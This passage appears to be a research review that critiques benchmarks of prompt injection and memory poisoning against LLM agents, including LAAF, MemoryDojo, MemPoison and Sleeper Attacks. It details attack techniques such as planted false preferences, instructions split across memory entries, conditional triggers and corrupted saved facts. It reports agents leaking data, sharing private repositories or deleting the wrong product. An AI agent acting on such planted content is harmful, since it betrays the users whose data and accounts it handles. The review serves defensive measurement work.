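Each stage in LAAF was an ordinary chat request with a different system prompt. There was no memory store, document index or audit log to attack. At the trigger stage, the system prompt told the model that its memory from earlier sessions had come back and that it should apply any standing instructions in it. At the persistence stage, the prompt welcomed the model back and said that its earlier permissions still held. At the trace-tampering stage, the prompt mentioned a security log that did not exist.

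The winning replies can be only loosely connected to the stages. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed the persistence stage by replying that it would decode an instruction and email a summary of the session to an outside address. Nothing had persisted, and the reply doesn't prove that any email was sent. GPT-4o mini failed the trace-tampering stage when a technique for leaking data through a link succeeded, though that technique doesn't involve altering a log. Llama 3.1 70B failed the injection stage by announcing that it had switched to an unrestricted mode. Claude 3 Haiku's failure at that stage was more substantial, because its reply contained a link with session data encoded in the address, so the reply itself could leak the data.

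The wording of the system prompts may also explain why some stages were harder than others. At the injection stage, the system prompt instructed the model to follow any formatting requirements in document metadata, which is one of the places where LAAF hides hostile text. At the evasion stage, it instructed the model to refuse encoded instructions and ignore directives in retrieved content. Three of the five models withstood all 100 evasion attempts in the second run. Atta and colleagues suggest that this stage triggers filters on the model's output, but the models may simply have followed their system prompt. That could be useful for a developer to know, but it would be little evidence of how hard evasion is as a stage of an attack.

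The stages also don't depend on one another. LAAF failed 100 times at reconnaissance against Claude 3 Haiku, then broke the injection stage on its first attempt. A breakthrough rate of 67% therefore means that LAAF succeeded in four out of six separate tests, not that an attack has a 67% chance of getting through every stage.

LAAF tests only the last of the five conditions for a leak in the invoice case, which is whether the agent acts on the false preference. It tests this only roughly, because the hostile text arrives in the chat request instead of as a memory entry.

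Atta and colleagues list the missing memory and document pipeline as the major limitation of their work. They say their results are necessary but not sufficient to show that such an attack would succeed on a real system. They put a full test, from storage to retrieval in a later session, at the top of their future work.

### Success per attempt and success within a budget

A breakthrough rate of 84% sounds as if most attacks succeed, but it can arise when nearly all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

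*S*(*K*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 2% and *K* = 100, this comes to 87%. In the second run, 25 of LAAF's 903 attempts succeeded, or about 2.8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Six of nine attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with four of 373, or about 1%, against GPT-4o mini.

The success rate for the same run depends heavily on how many attempts the tool is allowed at each stage. LAAF broke 5 of the 30 stages (17%) on the first attempt, 13 (43%) within five attempts, 15 (50%) within ten, 23 (77%) within fifty and 25 (83%) within a hundred.

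*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a clearer way to report tests that stop at the first success. It gives the share of cases in which an attack succeeds within *K* attempts and the average number of attempts per case, counting a failed case as the full budget. By the second measure, LAAF averaged 1.5 attempts per stage against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 62 against GPT-4o mini. These averages distinguish the two models much better than breakthrough rates of 100% and 67% do.

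*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports a similar pattern for automated attacks in simulated conversations. Stronger models take many more attempts to break, so limiting attempts protects them well but does little for weaker models. With a limit of five attempts, the LAAF run would have broken no stages against GPT-4o mini and six against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The formula often fails to predict how the success rate changes with the number of attempts. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

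One likely reason is that cases differ. Suppose that each attempt has a 4% chance of success in half the cases and no chance in the other half. The average is still 2%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 49% of cases, because more attempts don't help in the second half. An adaptive tool such as LAAF also builds on earlier results, so its chance of success may rise as it continues, or fall if it keeps varying a bad idea. For both reasons, testers have to make all 100 attempts to learn the success rate at that number.

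If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate per attempt could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That is close to LAAF's average over the entire run, so a dash in the table doesn't show that a stage is safer than average. Atta and colleagues rightly tell users to read such a result as "not broken within *N* attempts" rather than "secure".

The five models were also small or old by March 2026. The version of Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024. Newer models can do far better, at least on some tests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports a benchmark in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Muse Spark, the most robust model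 from another developer, and in 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks and scoring differ from LAAF's, so these numbers can't be compared with its breakthrough rates, but they make it hard to apply LAAF's results to current models.

A new model doesn't guarantee protection, however, because the setting also matters. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

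Readers can make such comparisons only when developers publish results for several budgets. In a comparison of safety documents from mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published such results for prompt injection, while OpenAI gave a single score and neither Google nor Meta showed how attack success grew with the number of attempts.

### The 2025 tests

Before LAAF, Atta and colleagues tested the same kind of attack with a fixed set of cases. They ran about 1,700 tests on versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama 3 and Mixtral, finishing in June 2025. They report that 43% of the tests led a model to execute hostile instructions.

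The 43% figure is the unweighted average of the five models' rates. Gemini had by far the highest rate, 71%, but took only 96 tests, while each of the others took about 400. Adding up the table gives 646 executed cases out of 1,701, or 38%. Either figure would be defensible if labeled correctly, but Atta and colleagues wrongly describe the 43% as a share of all tests.

A later version of the study revealed a more serious problem. In *LPCI*, which was not peer reviewed, Atta, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) report the same counts of executed cases for all five models and explain the procedure in more detail. They designed each case with a harmless-looking story, a hidden instruction and a phrase to trigger it later. But the test program decoded the instruction and sent it to the model in plain text, in a single message. They state that they did not simulate the chain of sessions. The program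 searched the model's reply for keywords to decide whether it had complied.

The 43% is therefore how often five models complied with a harmful instruction given to them directly. A single-turn scan like this can't show that an encoded instruction gets past a filter, because the program removed the encoding first. It also can't show that an instruction survives in memory. Yet the paper's findings include a Mixtral test in which a tool command from an earlier session took effect, which is hard to reconcile with a procedure that has only one message.

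The keyword search may also misclassify some responses, since a model that quotes a harmful command while refusing it might match the keywords for compliance. In one of a few demonstrations outside the main test, Atta and colleagues report that a stored instruction on the chatbot service Poe triggered the approval of an invoice in a later session. This is much closer to the attack they set out to study, but they give no counts or success rate for it.

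The evidence is weaker still for their proposed defences, which include checks on stored memory, digital signatures for tools and a risk score for incoming prompts. In the first version, Atta and colleagues write that the defences blocked 84.94% of attacks. ChatGPT blocked exactly the same share without them, 344 out of 405. A copying mistake seems more likely than two independent tests agreeing to the second decimal place. In the later version, Atta and colleagues claim instead that the defences cut the success rate from 43% to 5.3%. They don't describe how they tested this, so neither figure is good evidence that the defences work.

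### Does building on earlier successes help?

The main idea behind LAAF is that a text that breaks one stage makes a good starting point for the next. Testing this idea would require comparing LAAF with a search that starts afresh at each stage. Atta and colleagues claim in their abstract that LAAF is more efficient than random testing with single techniques, but they report no random test. Their baseline is the fixed set of cases from 2025.

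LAAF's success rates can't be compared directly with those from the 2025 tests, because LAAF's measure success within 100 attempts, while the earlier ones measure success per test. In its second run, LAAF's rate was 67% against GPT-4o mini, compared with 15% for ChatGPT in 2025, and 100% against Mixtral, compared with 49%. But if each of 100 independent tests had a 15% chance of success, at least one success would be practically certain. Per attempt, LAAF succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 38% in the 2025 tests.

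This doesn't mean the older method was better. Many LAAF candidates are disguised in ways that a small model might fail to decode, whereas the 2025 program sent plain text. The system prompts and model versions also differed. Atta and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, including the larger budget, and call the comparison directional evidence, but even the direction seems uncertain because the measure changed.

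Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* why such comparisons go wrong. An attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, and two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are. They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger sample would not help, because the two numbers measure survival over different periods. The rates must also be valid measurements, which depends on whether the judge (here a program that classifies replies) identifies real successes.

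LAAF's published results allow a rough check on whether earlier successes help. In the second run, LAAF broke 13 stages within ten attempts, each right after breaking another stage. During those first ten attempts, it either varies the previous winner within its category or draws a random candidate. In seven of the 13 cases, the new winner came from a different category than the previous one, so it must have been a random draw if LAAF followed its stated rules. Random candidates made up about 30% of the attempts but at least 54% of these quick successes.

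The thirteen cases give no evidence that reusing a successful text works better than starting again, but they are too few to be conclusive, and five come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, against which almost any attack succeeded. A proper test would run LAAF with and without reuse on the same models and stages, with the same number of attempts, and repeat both versions many times. Atta and colleagues plan a controlled comparison of this kind, with the adaptive search switched off and the tool limited to single techniques.

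## How is planted content followed from storage to a later action?

Unlike LAAF, the MemoryDojo benchmark connects the agent to a working memory system. Yang and colleagues add hostile text to a single tool result. The agent then carries out ordinary tasks, one per session, while the benchmark records what the memory system stores and returns and what the agent does.

### One hostile tool result, then ordinary tasks

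MemoryDojo has 155 trajectories, each a fixed series of tasks. In 93 of them, all the tasks come from one of AgentDojo's four domains, and each trajectory has 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix the domains and have up to 60 sessions. The remaining 31 use the same mixed tasks, but the memory system starts with a record of about 48 harmless conversations.

Each domain has its own attacker goal, such as a $10 transfer to a particular account or a favourable recommendation of a particular hotel. The hostile text appears only once, usually in the first session. Later tool results don't contain it, so it can reach a later session only through memory.

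The five memory systems work quite differently:

- A-MEM saves each session as a note, links related notes and may revise old ones.
- Graphiti turns sessions into a graph of people, things and relations, and returns facts about the relations.
- Letta keeps a small core memory in the agent's context in every session, and searches a conversation history and an archive.
- Mem0 extracts separate facts from each session.
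- Memora stores facts with links to the sessions they came from, and can return both.

According to Yang and colleagues, earlier benchmarks for memory attacks, such as AgentLAB, mostly keep the memory system fixed and vary the attack or the model.

### Measuring each stage

After the planting session, a language model judge searches the memory store for the planted content. It labels what it finds as the complete text, a rewritten version with the same meaning, or a fragment that keeps only part of the meaning. All three count as a successful insertion. The judge applies the same labels to whatever the memory system returns in later sessions.

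Suppose a tester makes *N* runs, with *L* later sessions among them in total. For each later session, let *r* be 1 if the memory system returns planted content and 0 if not. Let *a* be 1 if the agent achieves the attacker's objective and 0 if not. The main measures are then

- insertion rate = (runs with planted content in the store after the planting session) / *N*;
- retrieval rate = Σ*r* / *L*;
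- reach per later task = Σ*a* / *L*;
- reach per trajectory = (runs in which *a* = 1 at least once) / *N*.

Neither measure of reach counts the planting session, which has its own attack success rate.

The link between retrieval and reach is the share of retrievals on which the agent acts, Σ(*r* × *a*) / Σ*r*. If the agent never achieves the objective without receiving planted content, then

reach per later task = retrieval rate × action rate given retrieval.

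This is a shorter version of the five-condition chain for the invoice leak. The retrieval rate covers every later session, including those in runs where the memory system never saved the text, so it already includes failures to save the text or keep it. Multiplying it by the insertion rate would count those failures twice.

Counting fragments inflates the first two rates. An entry that kept the outside address but lost the instruction to send invoices there would probably count as a fragment. If the agent then did nothing with that entry, it would appear to have resisted the attack, even though the entry no longer contained a complete instruction.

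### Where the attack stops

Yang and colleagues first ran the 93 single-domain trajectories with ordinary hostile texts and GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model. All figures are percentages.

| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Action given retrieval | Reach per later task | Reach per trajectory | Success in planting session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92 | 89.84 | 23.39 | 21.02 | 45.70 | 25.27 |
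| Graphiti | 98.39 | 33.43 | 23.21 | 7.76 | 24.73 | 23.12 |
| Letta | 98.92 | 64.88 | 23.59 | 15.30 | 16.67 | 24.19 |
| Mem0 | 60.75 | 56.70 | 13.93 | 7.90 | 14.52 | 20.97 |
| Memora | 97.85 | 86.18 | 23.65 | 20.38 | 38.71 | 23.12 |

For Graphiti, 33.43% × 23.21% gives the 7.76% in the table. For Letta, 64.88% × 23.59% gives about 15.3%. The agent acts on retrieved content almost equally often with both systems, so Letta's reach is higher because it returns planted content more often. If Graphiti returned planted content as often as A-MEM does, and the agent's behaviour stayed the same, its reach would be 89.84% × 23.21%, or 20.9%, which is almost the same as A-MEM's.

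Graphiti stored some form of the hostile text in 98% of runs, so its lower reach doesn't show that it keeps such text out. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had saved the text word for word in its record of the session, but its search returned only relation facts, which didn't include the text. A developer who changed the search to return whole sessions could remove this protection without changing anything that looks like a security feature.

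Mem0 and Graphiti have almost the same reach, about 8%, but for different reasons. Reach alone would not show a tester that Graphiti mostly fails to find the text, while Mem0 often fails to save it. Mem0 saved no recognisable part of the text in about 39% of runs, possibly because its extraction of facts drops some of the detail. Once it had saved something, it usually returned it. Dividing its retrieval rate by its insertion rate gives about 93%, but this is only a rough estimate because the insertion rate counts runs while the retrieval rate counts tasks, which gives long trajectories more weight. The agent also acted on retrieved text less often with Mem0 than with the other systems.

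### What better wording changed

Yang and colleagues then had another language model improve the hostile texts for each memory system, using separate practice tasks. The next table gives the results before and after.

| Memory system | Retrieval | Action given retrieval | Reach per later task | Success in planting session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.84 → 93.37 | 23.39 → 47.13 | 21.02 → 44.01 | 25.27 → 19.35 |
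| Graphiti | 33.43 → 30.61 | 23.21 → 30.41 | 7.76 → 9.31 | 23.12 → 4.30 |
| Letta | 64.88 → 72.21 | 23.59 → 64.06 | 15.30 → 46.26 | 24.19 → 25.81 |
| Mem0 | 56.70 → 71.65 | 13.93 → 29.33 | 7.90 → 21.02 | 20.97 → 9.68 |
| Memora | 86.18 → 92.81 | 23.65 → 32.07 | 20.38 → 29.76 | 23.12 → 24.73 |

Letta's reach tripled, mostly because its action rate given retrieval rose by a factor of 2.7, while its retrieval rate rose by a factor of only 1.1. The decomposition suggests that action also mattered more for Mem0, whose retrieval rate rose by a factor of 1.3 and whose action rate given retrieval rose by a factor of 2.1. Yang and colleagues instead attribute Mem0's gain to its insertion rate, which rose from 60.75% to 77.42%. Graphiti still rarely returned the planted content, so better wording helped the attacker much less.

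With the original texts, success in the planting session was higher than reach per later task in all five systems, meaning that an agent was more likely to do what the attacker wanted on first reading the text than in an average later session. This counts against the idea that attacks through memory are always the greater danger. After the rewording, reach per later task was higher in all five systems. With Graphiti, success in the planting session fell from 23% to 4% while reach per later task rose slightly, so a tester who stopped after the planting session would have concluded that the new text was much weaker.

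The reversal doesn't hold for every model. Yang and colleagues tuned the improved texts only on GPT-5.6-Luna, then gave the same texts to three other models. With GPT-5.4-mini, success in the planting session exceeded reach per later task in all five memory systems. Reach per later task was higher in three systems with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and in two with GLM-5.3-Flash.

These runs also show how much the last step depends on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned planted content in every later session, but the agent achieved the attacker's objective in only 15% of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti returned planted content in 38% of later sessions, but the agent acted on fewer than 1% of those retrievals. Yang and colleagues changed the memory system's model along with the agent's, so not all of these differences come from the agent's decisions.

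### Why rates per task and per trajectory differ

A trajectory counts as reached if the attack works in at least one later task. Before the rewording, Graphiti had a higher reach per trajectory than Letta (24.73% against 16.67%) but half Letta's reach per later task.

The attack reached fewer trajectories with Letta than with Graphiti, but in those it reached, it succeeded in more later tasks on average. The 93 trajectories have 802 sessions, which leaves 709 after the planting sessions, or 7.6 per trajectory. In the trajectories it reached, the attack therefore succeeded in an average of 7.0 later tasks with Letta and 2.4 with Graphiti. Letta's core memory is a likely reason, because anything in it comes back in every session.

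Reach per trajectory is the more useful measure when a single harmful action is serious, such as a payment to the wrong account, because it shows how many trajectories contain at least one. If each action adds a little more damage, as with leaked invoices, reach per task is more informative. Reach per trajectory also rises with the number of later tasks, just as success within a budget rises with the number of attempts, so it means little unless that number is reported too.

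Success in the planting session and reach per trajectory are both shares of runs, so they can be compared directly. With A-MEM, the original texts succeeded in the planting session in 25.27% of runs and in at least one later session in 45.70%. Some runs may count toward both figures, but even if every run with an immediate success also had a later one, at least 20% of runs had a clean planting session followed by harm. After the rewording, the same subtraction gives at least 25% for Letta, 26% for Graphiti, 30% for Mem0, 42% for Memora and 52% for A-MEM. These runs are dormant attacks in Li and colleagues' sense.

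With the original texts, the subtraction gives no usable figure for Letta or Mem0 because their reach per trajectory was lower than their success in the planting session. Some attacks on them may still have been dormant, but the published totals aren't enough to tell.

### Copies in later entries

Planted content can outlast the entry that first held it. After Thursday's leak, the memory system receives a record of the session, including the email to the outside address, and may save a new entry stating that the agent sends invoices there. This copying of planted content into new or rewritten entries is called propagation. If the user later finds and deletes Monday's entry, the entry saved on Thursday will still be in memory.

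To measure propagation, Yang and colleagues mark the entries that the memory system wrote or changed in the planting session. They then sort every later session in which the memory system returns planted content by whether that content comes only from marked entries, only from other entries, or from both. A marked entry that stays in the store counts toward persistence only if the memory system returns it.

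With the original hostile texts, later copies contributed in 40% of such sessions for A-MEM, 38% for Memora, and between 18% and 23% for the other three systems. The systems usually retrieved the original entry as well. A-MEM retrieved copies without it in only 8% of the sessions, and Mem0 in fewer than 1%. After the rewording, copies contributed in 37% to 63% of such sessions, depending on the system.

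Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries may make the instruction look like an established practice, so the agent follows it more readily. The agent's actions could also be causing the matching entries, since an agent that carries out the hostile action more often produces more session records containing it. Testing the first explanation would require giving the agent one entry in some runs and several in others, while keeping the rest of its context the same.

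MemoryDojo probably understates propagation in some products because the session record it sends to the memory system leaves out the memory text that the agent received at the start. A product that saves its full context might copy the false preference even on Wednesday, when the agent does nothing with it.

### Unrelated tasks and a fuller memory

The 31 mixed trajectories show what happens when the later task has little to do with the attack. A-MEM retrieved planted content in 82% of later tasks in the attack's own domain and 66% of tasks in other domains. The agent acted on 27% of these retrievals in the attack's domain but only 5% in other domains. With Letta, the retrieval rate hardly changed between the two, but the share of retrievals the agent acted on fell from 66% to 12%. In both systems, the main protection in unrelated tasks was that the agent did not use the planted content it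 received.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) found that the protection came at a different stage, when memories are retrieved. They planted false memories about a user among harmless ones, then started new conversations with six models. The memory system retrieved the false memory 90–95% of the time when the user's request was related to it, but only 3–8% of the time when the request was unrelated.

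The difference between the two memory set-ups probably explains much of the disagreement. Pulipaka and colleagues used a separate language model to select the relevant memories. A-MEM returns a fixed number of the closest matches, so when the store contains only a few notes, it may return a planted entry even if the match is poor.

The trajectories with earlier conversations test that directly. The figures below, again in percentages, compare the mixed tasks without and with the harmless history.

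| Memory system | Retrieval | Reach per later task | Reach per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99 → 37.98 | 8.24 → 4.66 | 46.77 → 31.45 |
| Graphiti | 13.17 → 5.32 | 2.73 → 1.54 | 25.00 → 12.90 |
| Letta | 55.66 → 7.94 | 14.29 → 0.00 | 37.90 → 0.00 |
| Mem0 | 38.02 → 19.38 | 6.43 → 2.58 | 32.26 → 21.77 |
| Memora | 74.42 → 44.18 | 8.44 → 5.32 | 60.48 → 45.16 |

Four of the five systems still saved the planted content in over 95% of runs, and Mem0 did so in just under half, much as before. The history mainly reduced retrieval. Letta changed most, and Yang and colleagues suspect that existing memories affect what it promotes to its core memory. In a separate test, the text was planted halfway through a single-domain trajectory, when memory already held some earlier tasks. This cut the rate at which the text reached each later task in Letta from 46% to 7%, while Mem0's rate rose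 slightly, from 21% to 25%.

In Memora, the attack succeeded in 5.32% of later tasks, but 45.16% of trajectories contained at least one success. A developer who saw only the first figure might think the agent was close to safe. The trajectories have an average of 21 later tasks, so a small chance in each adds up. If every task had carried an independent 5.32% chance, the attack would have succeeded at least once in about 59% of trajectories of these lengths. The actual figure is lower because successes cluster in some trajectories, with an average of about 2.5 in each trajectory that had any.

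Tests that begin with an empty store may therefore overstate the danger to someone who has used an agent for months. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly criticises an earlier study for relying largely on idealised or controlled settings. That study reported that its attack got hostile entries into memory over 95% of the time and succeeded over 70% of the time on most datasets.

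A large store does not always protect the user, though. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) increased the number of harmless entries from 100 to 3,000. Retrieval fell from 99% to 77% in the worst-affected set-up, but 59–69% of attacks still succeeded from start to finish. Their later requests always came from the subject area the attacker had targeted, whereas many of MemoryDojo's later tasks were unrelated to the attack.

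### How the content gets written

In MemoryDojo, the memory system processes each session after it ends. Other agents write to memory in several ways, and a text that gets through one may fail in another. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four routes, each of which could save the false preference about invoices:

- The email tells the agent to remember something, and the agent obeys.
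- The agent's system prompt tells it to save useful information, and the agent judges the preference useful.
- The agent summarises a session when its context fills up or the session ends, and the summary includes the preference.
- The agent turns a completed task into a skill, and the skill includes the extra copy as one of its steps.

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 cases around these routes and tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. After the first session, they checked whether the hostile instruction was in memory. In a second session, they made a related request and checked whether the agent's behaviour reflected the instruction.

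Their terms are easy to misread. Their "attack success rate" is the share of cases in which the instruction gets into memory, whether or not it causes harm. Their "retrieval success rate" is the share of those successful writes that later influence the agent, so it covers both retrieval and action. Because the second rate counts only cases in which the write succeeded, multiplying the two gives the share of all cases in which the attack works from start to finish.

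| Type of attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: influence if written | OpenClaw: product | HERMES: written | HERMES: influence if written | HERMES: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.3 | 44.2 | 8.1 | 42.7 | 86.3 | 36.8 |
| Command tied to a common user reply | 67.9 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 76.0 | 92.8 | 70.5 |
| Claim repeated until a summary keeps it | 45.1 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 59.5 |
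| Plausible false fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 64.5 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
| False record of a past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 3.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 | 26.0 |
| Hostile step in a new skill | – | – | – | 58.3 | 61.7 | 36.0 |

The dashes appear because OpenClaw has no route for creating skills. On OpenClaw, the command tied to a user's reply gets into memory almost four times as often as the direct command, but the full attack succeeds at nearly the same rate with either. A developer who looked only at what gets written to memory would give the reply-tied command far more attention than the direct one, with little reason.

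The products average about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES across attack types. HERMES writes to memory more freely and puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls the search tool. HERMES has the always-loaded memory that Brodt and colleagues describe, and the results suggest that this design makes a large practical difference. But the two agents differ in both how they write to memory and how they retrieve from it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

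The same study tested four filters that scan incoming text for prompt injection. The best detected 84% of attacks with recognisable wording, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Such a filter would be more likely to stop an email that orders the agent to save a preference than one that mentions, as if in passing, where the user's invoices go.

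Dash and colleagues note that they tested only one model. They also note that for email, Slack and web browsing, they placed the hostile text beside the user's request, labelled as untrusted outside data, so the agent did not have to fetch it with a tool. Those cases are better evidence about how hostile text gets stored and influences later actions than about how it would first reach an agent.

### Split and conditional content

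A check on each new memory entry works only if something in that entry looks wrong. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks whose entries don't look wrong. Its benchmark has 1,227 cases at three levels. At the first level, one entry contains the whole false claim. At the second, the attacker divides the claim among several entries that each look harmless. One email might mention a new invoice archive, another might say that the archive should hold copies of all invoices, and a third might give its address. At the third level, an entry takes effect only under a particular condition, such as the preparation of a monthly report.

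*MemPoison* (2026), an unrelated paper, finds that earlier attacks work less well on memory systems than on document indexes, partly because a memory system rewrites text before saving it and may lose the wording meant to match a later request. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that planted content did the most harm when the system saved it in intact pieces and less when the system broke it into facts.

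Across ten models, agents completed 94% of the tasks correctly when memory contained no planted content. When it did contain planted content, they gave the attacker's intended response in 63% of cases. The rate was 45% for single entries, 52% for split content and 77% for conditional content. The tester always supplies the request that meets the condition, so the 77% rate does not account for the chance that the condition never arises.

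Defences at different stages worked best against different attacks. A consistency check before writing reduced the rate to 5% for single entries, but only to 23% for split content and 28% for conditional content. Favouring reliable sources during retrieval cut the rate for split content to 17%, but left single entries at 44% and hardly affected conditional content, which stayed at 72%. Split content can be disrupted during retrieval because the attack often needs all its pieces to be retrieved together.

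Gao and colleagues also recorded where attacks stopped when a defence checked new memory entries. They counted how often the defence blocked the planted content, how often the memory system failed to return it, how often it came back without causing harm, and how often it caused harm. To confirm that the content had caused the harm, they removed the planted entries and repeated the request. Of the split attacks, 39% got into memory but failed because not all the pieces came back. When all the pieces came back, 84% of the attacks caused harm. Of the conditional attacks, 47% ended in harm.

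These shares are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because the 47% is higher than the rate for conditional content under most of the defences Gao and colleagues tested. The two analyses may therefore cover different sets of runs. The breakdown is more useful for comparing where the three kinds of attack stop than for estimating how often each succeeds.

### When stage rates cannot be multiplied

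When a model rarely saves hostile content, there are few cases for testing what happens afterwards. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the planted memories meant to change an agent's actions. The researchers therefore measured writing to memory separately, and tested retrieval and use on samples of the same size for every model.

Testing the stages separately revealed a weakness that a test of the whole chain would have hidden. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 controlled its own memory, it saved 6.5% of the planted memories, by far the lowest rate of the six models. But once a planted memory was in its context for a related task, the model acted on it 60% of the time. Most of its resistance came from refusing to save these memories, so it would have much less protection if another program wrote to the memory store.

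However, multiplying the three rates gives a less reliable estimate when they come from separate samples. For GPT-5.4, the rates on related agent tasks were 97%, 98% and 83%, which multiply to 79%. When Pulipaka and colleagues connected the stages, the highest success rate for any of the six models was 66%. One possible reason is that the memories a model saves differ from those in the sample used to test retrieval and use.

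Improving an attack at one stage can also weaken it at another. Zang and colleagues tested four existing attacks and found that when the attacker changed the text to make it easier to retrieve, the share of texts whose hostile meaning survived being written to memory fell from 59.4% to 47.3%, averaged over four memory systems. The writing step also lowered the retrieval rate, from 93.1% when the researchers put the original text straight into the store to 77.9% when the memory system first processed it in its usual way. A tester who plants an entry by hand may therefore overestimate how often the system would retrieve an entry it had written itself.

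Zang and colleagues then developed an attack that takes all three stages into account, and reported average rates of 76.1% for writing, 94.2% for retrieval and 73.4% for use. The rate for use already covers the whole chain, so it should not be multiplied by the other two. Retrieval can be more common than successful writing because it counts any memory derived from the text, even one that has lost its hostile meaning. Without planted content, the agents did what the attacker wanted in only 0.35% of cases, so chance explains almost none of the 73.4%.

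In Zang and colleagues' tests, 76.1% of the planted texts were stored and 73.4% changed the agent's behaviour, which suggests that about 96% of the stored texts had an effect. In MemoryDojo, even the improved texts led to action in at most 64% of the sessions in which GPT-5.6-Luna received them. But Zang and colleagues followed each planting with a request in the area the attacker had chosen, while MemoryDojo gave the agent its next task.

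## Do delayed tests find failures that single-request tests miss?

To tell whether the delay matters, a tester needs a matched baseline, which is a test of the same attack goal within one request. Without it, a high success rate in a delayed test could hide the fact that the agent would have failed just as often if the attacker had asked for the same harm at once. Li and colleagues include a matched baseline in their benchmark for Sleeper Attacks, which an adversary plants during one request to take effect during another. In their tests of seven models, delayed attacks succeeded several times as often as immediate ones. Some of the gap comes from other differences between the two tests, so the results are better evidence that delayed attacks succeed more often than of how much more often.

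### Three kinds of planted content

The benchmark has 474 cases, each with a harmful goal such as an unauthorised payment, a stolen password or a leak of private data. Li and colleagues run each case in four settings, which makes 1,896 instances. In the direct setting, the hostile text appears in a tool result while the agent is handling a request, and the attack has to succeed before the agent finishes that request. In the other three settings, the text goes into the conversation history, memory or a skill, and a second, harmless request follows.

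The cases use three attack strategies:

- A retained instruction tells the agent to do something harmful when a later request arrives, such as sending the next invoice to an outside address.
- A retained request for missing information covers actions for which the attacker lacks a detail. An attacker who wants access to a private folder but doesn't know its name could plant text that makes the agent ask the user for the name and then share the folder.
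- A corrupted fact replaces a saved detail, such as a customer's billing address. The user later asks the agent to send an invoice to the address on file, and the agent sends it to the attacker.

In one run of the second kind, the planted text was in a skill for location searches. The user asked Qwen3.5-Plus to find coffee shops. The agent asked the user for the ID of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator, gave that person access to the repository, and then listed the coffee shops. In a run with a corrupted fact, the user asked Qwen3.5-Flash to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent used the right tool but deleted the wrong product because the attacker had changed the saved product ID.

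Li and colleagues use a language model to simulate the tools, so they can test payments and deletions without carrying them out.

### Success with and without a delay

The table gives the average success rate of the seven models, in percent.

| Strategy | Direct | Conversation history | Memory | Skills | Average of the three delayed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained instruction | 8.8 | 27.0 | 32.4 | 39.2 | 32.9 |
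| Retained request for missing information | 0.5 | 25.7 | 31.5 | 39.0 | 32.1 |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1 | 68.9 | 40.7 | 58.8 | 56.1 |

Li and colleagues' own averages are lower (26.8%, 24.2% and 45.6%) because they include the direct setting.

Every case appears in all four settings, so subtracting the direct rate from a delayed rate gives the minimum share of cases in which the agent resisted the direct attack but not the delayed one. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, with retained instructions in skills, testing only the direct attack would have missed failures in at least 86% of cases.

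The results for retained instructions also show how much the ranking of models depends on the setting.

| Model | Direct | Conversation history | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 24.1 | 37.7 | 80.2 | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9 | 74.1 | 21.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 6.2 | 9.3 | 25.3 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 3.7 | 13.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
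| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3.1 | 13.0 | 35.2 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.1 | 42.0 | 25.3 | 0.0 |

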